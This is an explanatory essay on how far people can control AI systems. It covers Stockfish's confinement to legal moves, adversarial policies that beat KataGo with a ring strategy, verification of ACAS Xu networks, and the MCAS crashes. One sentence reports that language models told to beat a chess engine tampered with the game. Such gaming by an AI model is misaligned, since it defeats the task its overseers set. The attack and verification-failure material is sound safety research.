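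Yampolskiy could correctly reply that superintelligence means outperforming people at nearly everything, and that Stockfish would fail in a new domain. But it would fail because its builders made it only for chess, not because it is deterministic. With eight threads Stockfish is no longer deterministic, and it still can't play draughts.

A weaker, more plausible version of the claim is that determinism is much less useful for checking a system that acts in the outside world, because the checker can replay old situations but can't list the new ones. Nobody can exactly repeat its inputs, such as the traffic on a road at a particular moment. In chess, the whole input is a position and a few settings, which anyone can write on one line.

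Yampolskiy also claims that if a system "is not algorithmic, like a neural network", then "by definition you do not control it". Taken literally, the premise is wrong, because Stockfish's trained network is an algorithm, a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple comparisons. Yampolskiy may mean that no person wrote the rule it uses to judge a position, which is true.

People control the network in some respects. They can find out its score for any position by running it. They can confine it, because it only returns a score to the search. They can also replace it. SPEC's version of Stockfish has a setting that switches to an older scoring formula written by hand, and SPEC's test runs some positions with both the network and the formula.

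Correcting a single mistake is harder in a trained network than in a handwritten formula. If a formula overvalues knights, a programmer can find the number for knights and lower it. A trained network has no such number, and retraining it to fix one position may change its scores for many others. Barak and Edelman describe AI chess systems as largely "black boxes" that even their creators cannot fully understand, and so cannot fully predict or control. This fairly describes Stockfish's scoring, but people can limit what the program can do without understanding how it scores positions.

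### Only legal moves

At each turn, ordinary handwritten code lists the legal moves. The search scores moves on that list and returns one of them. The network can influence which move is chosen, but it can't add moves to the list. So whatever numbers the network contains, even random ones, the output is a legal move, and the worst that can happen on the board is that the program loses the game. This argument applies to every position without anyone having to examine them, much as the proof about the thermostat didn't depend on its stored temperatures.

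People have much more control over the consequences of Stockfish's moves than over their quality. They can't guarantee that a move is good, but they can be confident that the program will only play chess, because its design gives it no other way to act. Yampolskiy wrote that Deep Blue would try to win "using any actions available to it", and the only actions available to a chess engine are legal moves.

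By contrast, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some language models told to beat a chess engine tampered with the game instead of outplaying it.

The argument depends on the rest of the program working. Stockfish is written in C++, where a memory error can have almost any effect, and it runs with the permissions its user gives it. SPEC notes that some systems give each thread too little memory by default, which can make the program crash and return no move. An operating system that blocks access to the network and other files adds a second barrier that doesn't depend on the engine's code being correct.

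Harm can also come from what people do with a legal move. A player who secretly receives Stockfish's suggestions during a tournament is cheating, although the program is working as usual. Restricting the program to legal moves limits harm only because a chess move does so little by itself. If someone connected the program's output to a floodgate that opened whenever it moved a rook, the restriction would no longer keep anyone safe.

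### Fortresses

Stockfish misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. One kind is the fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through even with many extra pieces. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which White has extra rooks but nothing useful to do with them, while Black can safely move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A person can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search reaches far enough ahead to run into the fifty-move rule.

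The author reports that Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies more heavily on its neural network, does no better in these positions. The author also describes studies (composed chess problems) that last a couple of hundred moves. People can follow them because each move is forced, while an engine has to deal with the many side branches. So one can deny that Stockfish is superhuman in every position, but not because it is deterministic.

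Newer versions can handle at least some positions of this kind. Ajedrecista gave Stockfish 18 an ending with a bishop and three pawns on each side, which White could draw by trapping Black's king in a corner. The score stayed level up to a search depth of 92, favoured Black by between a tenth and a third of a pawn at 93, and returned to level at 94, after seven minutes and 785 million positions. The program recommended the right move throughout.

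According to a comment on the LessWrong post, the weakness has lasted because of how changes to Stockfish are tested. Each change has to pass a long series of games between the old and new versions. Fortresses are rare, so code that recognises them has not won enough extra points to justify making the program more complicated. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a version that fixed the problem but was slightly weaker overall. If so, people could correct this fault but have chosen not to, because the developers test for game results, and a wrong score for a drawn position seldom changes the result.

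That test measures how often a weakness matters against another copy of Stockfish. It gives much less information about how the engine would do against an opponent who looks for the weakness, as researchers have done with Go programs.

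## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by a simple strategy

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo in almost every game but loses to amateurs.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

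### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

KataGo learns only by playing against itself, as its creator Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program uses both in a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The score is roughly

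score = V + α × P × √n / (1 + N)

Here V is the average winning estimate over the positions already examined after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of positions examined after it, n is the total number examined after all the moves available at that point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the program follows the move that looks best for the opponent.

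The network then evaluates the new position, and the program updates its averages and starts again from the current position on the board. Go programmers call each pass a visit. After a set number of visits, the program plays a move, usually the one it has visited most.

Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those the search produced, and its estimates of who will win come closer to the actual results. The improved network then makes the next searches better.

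Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than about 128 search visits a move, better than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it in July 2026, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also had only 20 seconds a move, and Shin lost the first game badly.

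Nobody can list what KataGo would do in every position, because Go has about 10^172 positions, more than 10^127 times as many as chess. KataGo also chooses its moves partly at random, so it may answer the same position with different moves. People can check its moves against exact answers only in special cases, such as the endgame puzzles that Husna and Müller (2024) used in *Analysing KataGo*.

### Training a program to beat it

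Wang and colleagues' attacking program works much like KataGo, but with a far smaller network and two changes to the method. First, it trains against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Second, its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use the numbers inside it.

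The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game. Once it won more than half its games against one version, it moved on to a stronger one. Later the researchers raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The researchers' first attacker beat KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules it had trained with. The attacker won 99.9% of these games, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a handwritten rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But the rule also forced KataGo to move in some standoffs where it should have passed, because whoever moves first loses stones.

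Training a new attacker against the patched program produced a different and much stronger attack. This one took 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it also works on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

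### A group that forms a ring

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game move by move. The attacker opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, as would a strong human. Around move 20 the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board that appears to have no chance of surviving. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring.

From move 74 the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. For more than a hundred moves KataGo could save its stones with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find. At move 189 KataGo loses its last chance to save them, and the attacker then captures the ring and wins. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

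The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. In one position, the researchers changed the colour of a single stone, which opened the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. The player gets the program to surround a small group, then surrounds the resulting ring and secures the capture before the program defends. The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

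Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS Go server. He beat this program even after giving it a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo. A professional with nine extra stones would normally beat any opponent.

The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the attacking program won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, although it was using KataGo's network to predict their moves. People have done better, using the ring to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. An experienced player in the LessWrong discussion *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggests this is because the programs all misjudge the same final positions, but the attacking program had memorised particular sequences for reaching them,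 which other programs don't always follow.

The attacker plays poorly against everyone else. It played over 2,300 games on KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no single rating scale can represent all three results.

### Retraining, repeated attacks and a new design

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo to handle rings by starting about one in 1,200 of its training games from a position partway through the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version using only 32 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits per move.

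*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks, tried two others, and trained new attackers against each defended program.

Retraining on known positions still stopped old attacks but not new ones. In one new attack, which didn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones and then couldn't capture one back because of the rule against repeating an earlier position.

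For the second defence, the team ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version nearly always beat the attackers from earlier rounds if it searched a little, but it lost to new ones. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go and lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it started from.

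The third defence was a different network design. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, one that fails for large groups. The team therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. The program reached the level of top human players but also lost to the ring strategy.

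| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Retraining, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retraining, December 2023 network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Retraining, May 2024 network | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Retraining, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
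| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 visits. Still, the attackers of the first two defences needed only 5% to 26% as much computation as the networks they beat. The transformer's attacker used more than four times as much computation as the transformer, but only because the team had trained the transformer briefly.

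Tseng and colleagues also assess whether the defended programs are "human-robust", meaning that a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in their games and reliably do much better. None of them is, because an amateur can avoid nearly all of these losses, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring.

### The 2026 networks

KataGo has since moved to transformers. In July 2026, its developers released the first official version that supports them, and its training games began to use them at the end of August. The strongest network with a reliable rating on the KataGo website is now a transformer. The site's ratings are based on about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, and the site reports no tests against ring attacks.

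Nobody appears to have published such a test for these networks. The 2024 experiment makes it doubtful that the new design alone fixes the problem, but it isn't conclusive. That transformer was trained with about a seventieth of the computation used for KataGo's May 2024 network, and Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper one might not have the weakness. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He did not present results against a particular network.

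Another possible cause is self-play, which the transformers still use. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the strange positions that it evaluates wrongly.

### Average strength and the worst case

A program that is strong on average against its usual opponents can still do badly in the worst case, against the opponent best able to beat it. Suppose one ordinary game in 10,000 produces a large ring, and KataGo loses all of those games. Its overall win rate falls by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in its rating. But an opponent who knows about the ring can produce one in nearly every game.

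KataGo's weakness is a problem for Yampolskiy's argument that builders can, at least in theory, counter every bad decision a narrow system could make, because its choices are finite. Go has exact rules and a finite board, and an attacker has at most 362 options per turn, counting the 361 points and a pass. Yet KataGo played tens of millions of training games, and enthusiasts and professionals used it for years, before anyone is known to have exploited the ring. Patching then stopped the known attacks, but attackers could still find others with fairly little effort.

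The argument still holds in theory, because a complete solution of Go, like the noughts-and-crosses table, would have no such weakness. But people have only samples of play for the full-sized board, and these give little evidence of how a program will do against an opponent unlike any in them.

Better defences may exist. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, so a program trained against enough different attacks might become very hard to beat. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and they suggest looking for faster ways to find attacks. They also propose training against a variety of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. Wang and colleagues add that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and that researchers should test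 the method in other games.

### What a harmless loss leaves open

A lost game is arguably harmless because KataGo, like a chess engine, is confined to making moves on a board. People can also switch the program off whenever they like.

The reply doesn't help with the other parts of control. People can't know in advance where KataGo will make a disastrous move, and its estimate of its chance of winning gives almost no warning. They can only partly correct the weakness, since some version of it has remained after each round of retraining. A player who studies with KataGo will therefore occasionally get a confident evaluation that is badly wrong.

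Elsewhere the cost could be much higher. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences.

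## Aircraft software: a verified neural network and a simple program behind two crashes

A single mistake in aviation can kill hundreds of people, so strong average performance isn't enough. Researchers have proved that prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, obey several safety rules. MCAS, a much simpler program on the Boeing 737 MAX, worked as designed and still helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people.

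### A table squeezed into 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Engineers have been developing a successor, ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft whether to turn when another one, the intruder, comes near. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list its seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder;
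- the direction of the intruder;
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own;
- the aircraft's own speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The system returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3 degrees.

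The designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table, much as programmers do for chess endings. Aircraft are less predictable than chess pieces, so the designers weighed the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of needless alerts and allowed for uncertainty about the true situation.

The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which may be too much for an aircraft's certified computers. Researchers therefore tried replacing it with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A network has about 13,000 learned numbers, and all 45 fit in under three megabytes.

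The networks are harder to check than the table. A person or program can check a table entry by entry, but a network also accepts all the values between those entries. If each of the five inputs is a 32-bit number, there are up to 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests can't rule out a faulty advisory in the cases between those tested.

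### A rule for every input in a range

Katz and colleagues instead wrote down rules, or properties, that a network should obey for every input in a stated range. One of them concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away (about 460 to 550 metres);
- its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- it is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction;
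- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960.

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

A program called Reluplex checks this by searching for an input within those ranges for which "clear of conflict" does have the lowest score. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in those ranges.

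The search is difficult because of the network's units. Each unit adds up the values from the previous layer, multiplied by learned weights, and adds a constant. It then applies a simple rule called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is on if z is positive and off if z is negative. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can determine whether a set of linear equations and limits has a solution. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 10^90.

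### A network with two units

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input x, two units a and b, and one output y:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b
```

To check a claim that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1, Reluplex looks for a counterexample, with x in that range and y at least 0.5. It treats the number going into each unit and the number coming out as separate values, which can temporarily break the rule relating them. It starts with every value set to zero and fixes one problem at a time.

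| Step | x | Into a | Out of a | Into b | Out of b | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not a + b |
| Raise a's output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a's output doesn't match its input |
| Raise a's input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a's input is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b's input is not −x |
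| Lower b's input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The search has found a counterexample, x = 0.5, without ever having to guess whether a unit was on or off.

A proof often requires splitting the problem into cases. Take the claim that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output can be as high as 1, so a rough estimate only shows that y is at most 2. Splitting on unit a settles the matter:

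- If a is on, x is at least 0. Then b is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1.
- If a is off, x is at most 0. Then a is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1.

The value of y cannot reach 1.5 in either case, so the claim is true. Two units have four on-off combinations, but the checker had to check only two cases because the state of a determined the state of b.

Reluplex can sometimes avoid even that split by tightening limits. A violation requires y to be at least 1.5. Since b is at most 1, a would have to be at least 0.5, so a is on and x is at least 0.5. Then b is zero and y equals x, which can't exceed 1, so a violation is impossible and the claim is proved.

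The same techniques make the full-sized networks manageable. Reluplex splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair it. Katz and colleagues often found that once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the tightened limits determined the states of all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Some properties may therefore take far longer to check than others, even on networks of the same size.

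### What the proofs found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The times below are totals over all the networks that gave an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
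| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
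| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network's output differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it.

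The 35 counterexamples to property 2 had a different explanation. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get a poor score for "clear" even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the fault lay in the rule, which was stricter than what people wanted from the system.

### How large a network people can verify now

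Verification has become much faster since 2017. A program called α,β-CROWN won an annual competition between verification tools in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026 against twelve others, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

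In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1. PyRAT, a French tool that runs on a graphics processor, took under three seconds for each network. The totals also imply that the tools found a counterexample to property 7, a case in which a network advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. Reluplex had run out of time on that property. Not every counterexample is a fault, because the competition tests the first four properties on all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out.

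The table shows how the winner did on several kinds of network.

| Network | Learned numbers | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Classifier for small images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

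A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The network with 138 million numbers is about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but each question about it concerns slight changes to one particular image, and a proof does not cover other images. Even tiny transformers are hard to verify, because they use more complicated calculations than ReLUs. The designers of the transformer test had also removed the easiest questions from it.

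One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But Ladner and colleagues note that the test contains few known counterexamples, so a false proof could go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Even the largest verified networks are much smaller than today's leading general AI systems, although some researchers hope to prove safety properties of these larger systems too.

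### Rounding errors

Most checkers treat a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each calculation. Reluplex also rounds, so it measures its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate a proof in practice. They used MIPVerify, which checks whether small changes to an image can alter an image classifier's answer. They dimmed images that had passed the check until each one only just passed. For each dimmed image, they found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, then made tiny random adjustments to the pixels.

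They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network gave a different answer for an image that the checker had declared safe. These starting images had altered brightness, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images. Jia and Rinard add that other researchers had already seen Reluplex occasionally give wrong results.

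Each possible repair has a drawback. Exact arithmetic is likely to be too slow, and both the network and the checker would have to use it. A checker can round cautiously, so that its limits always include the true value, but its proof then applies only to particular ways of running the network. Another option is to build networks from coarse, fixed steps so that rounding can't change the result, much as Stockfish uses whole numbers.

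For ACAS Xu, rounding matters only where two scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard had to search for such inputs, and an aircraft would have to come across one by chance. Rounding is therefore unlikely to cause a collision, but it makes these results less certain than people expect a mathematical proof to be.

Programming mistakes in the checkers are a more ordinary problem. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers want every tool to eventually publish proofs that a separate program can check, like those for the Los Alamos chess solution.

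### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each ACAS Xu property concerns one advisory at one moment. In a real encounter, the aircraft turns, the intruder moves, and the network receives new inputs, including its own last advisory. A series of advisories could fail even if each seemed reasonable. For example, advisories that alternated between turning left and turning right would keep the aircraft roughly on its original course.

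Katz and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest combining their method with earlier work that identified, for a table-based version of ACAS X, regions from which a collision can't occur. A proof that the aircraft won't collide would also need assumptions about how quickly the aircraft responds and what the intruder does.

Some newer tests include the vehicle's motion in the network that the tools check. One in the 2026 competition checks whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable in two dimensions, and two tools settled all 80 questions. But a small neural network approximates the physics of the drone's motion. The proof applies to that approximation, so someone still has to compare the approximation with a real drone.

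Proofs of this kind also can't cover a broken sensor. If an intruder is 1,500 feet ahead and the sensor reports 50,000, the network may output "clear of conflict" without violating any property, because the properties refer to the reported distance. The proofs can cover slight inaccuracies. Katz and colleagues tested whether small input changes could alter the advisory in five situations, letting every input vary by up to 0.1. In three of them, Reluplex proved that the advisory would stay the same. In the other two, it found that a change of 0.05 or less was enough to alter it.

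### MCAS: one sensor and one command

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) received a false reading of this kind. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the plane's engines were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. MCAS was supposed to make the plane handle like its predecessors, and Boeing indicated that pilots would therefore not need simulator training for it.

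MCAS was a narrow, simple and deterministic program. Its basic rule was to tilt the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down if the flaps were up, a pilot was flying by hand and the angle of attack was too high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a plane can stall if that angle gets too high.

With a working sensor, the measured angle falls as the nose comes down, and MCAS stops. But if the sensor is stuck on a high reading, lowering the nose doesn't change the measurement. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives describes how a single falsely high reading could lead to repeated nose-down commands. The pilots could pull the nose up, but the program would then push it down again.

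On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS was getting data from only one angle sensor, which was faulty, according to a summary of the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT). On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again acted on false readings from one sensor.

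### How control failed

Boeing's engineers could have worked out in advance what MCAS would do for any sensor reading. The pilots couldn't, because nobody had told them about the program, which KNKT calls an "undisclosed" system. A program can therefore be predictable to its developers but not to the people who have to deal with it.

MCAS could only adjust the tail, an output as limited as a chess engine's, but that was enough to cause a disaster. It could also repeat the command, so there was no effective limit on how far it could move the tail in total.

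Pilots could stop MCAS, but it was difficult. Two cockpit switches cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and the crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight used them and landed safely. The next day's crew did not know about MCAS and had to diagnose the problem while warnings sounded and the plane kept pitching down.

People also missed chances to correct the fault. KNKT found that the problem had started after the faulty sensor was installed. The previous crew reported the problem incompletely, and nobody fixed it before the next flight. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave pilots further instructions, but the 737 MAX kept flying with the same software until the second crash. The FAA then grounded it for 20 months.

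The program was only one of the causes of the Lion Air crash. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) summarises them as shortcomings in design and certification, maintenance problems and pilot errors. Still, the decision to rely on one sensor let a single broken part set off the whole sequence.

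### What a proof would have caught

MCAS would probably have passed verification against this specification: "When the flaps are up, a pilot is flying by hand and the measured angle is too high, push the nose down." It did what the specification required on both flights.

A better specification might have been that no single faulty sensor may cause MCAS to push the nose down further than the pilots can correct. MCAS would have failed that test, and because the program was so simple, a verifier or a careful engineer working by hand could have found the counterexample quickly. The crashes are therefore evidence that someone must first think of the right specification, including broken equipment and surprised pilots, not that people can't verify narrow systems.

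The table sets out how far a proof about a program helps with each kind of fault.

| Source of the fault | Example | Would a proof reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program breaks its specification | An ACAS Xu network disagreed with the table after "weak left" | Yes |
| The specification is too strict | "Clear" must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant | Partly: counterexamples prompt people to reconsider the rule |
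| The specification leaves out a danger | MCAS could repeat its command without an effective limit | No |
| An input is false | One angle sensor gave a high reading | Only if the specification covers broken sensors |
| People lack information or miss a repair | Pilots didn't know about MCAS, and an incomplete report left the fault in place | No |

Researchers proved useful facts about ACAS Xu's networks, even though the networks contain hundreds of thousands of learned numbers that no person can interpret. MCAS, a program that an engineer could explain in a minute, contributed to 346 deaths. How easily people can understand a program is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to use. However, the networks that Katz and colleagues checked were an early prototype, so they have no service record to compare with that of MCAS.

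Simplicity did make MCAS easier to repair than KataGo, which has not been shown to lose its weakness against rings after years of retraining. Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both of the plane's angle sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always override it with the control column. Boeing said the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again", which is plausible for a single broken sensor. But two sensors that failed in the same way could still agree, so the limits on what MCAS can do also matter.

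MCAS also acted more directly than ACAS Xu does. It moved the plane's tail itself, and the pilots had to work out what was happening before they could intervene. ACAS Xu returns an advisory, which a remote pilot or another program still has to carry out.

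## Advice without action: Karnofsky's tool AI and Bengio's Scientist AI

ACAS Xu advises a turn and leaves someone else to make it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky proposed the same division of labour for AI of any ability, including AI far more intelligent than people. He was then helping to run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to give future AI systems goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky suspected that such systems might not need goals at all.

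Under this proposal, people stay in control because nothing happens until one of them acts on the program's advice. People can list everything a noughts and crosses program might do, but this proposal doesn't require such a list, and the program doesn't have to be narrow. If the idea works, society could have general AI without most of the danger, which would weaken the case for building only specialised tools.

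### A map that doesn't drive

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Users can ask for a different route or ignore the advice, and the program has no reason to trick them.

Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step, which is to calculate the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. They differ in the second step:

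- a tool explains the calculation to the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well;
- an agent carries out A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose what the second step does. Karnofsky thinks they can separate them in nearly all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best few answers with their scores.

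Karnofsky calls the general version "tool-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark later used "tool AI" in a different sense. Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an "oracle", which other writers had pictured as an agent that people lock in a box and question. A tool has no wishes that confinement could frustrate. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but Karnofsky sees no reason to expect deliberate deception.

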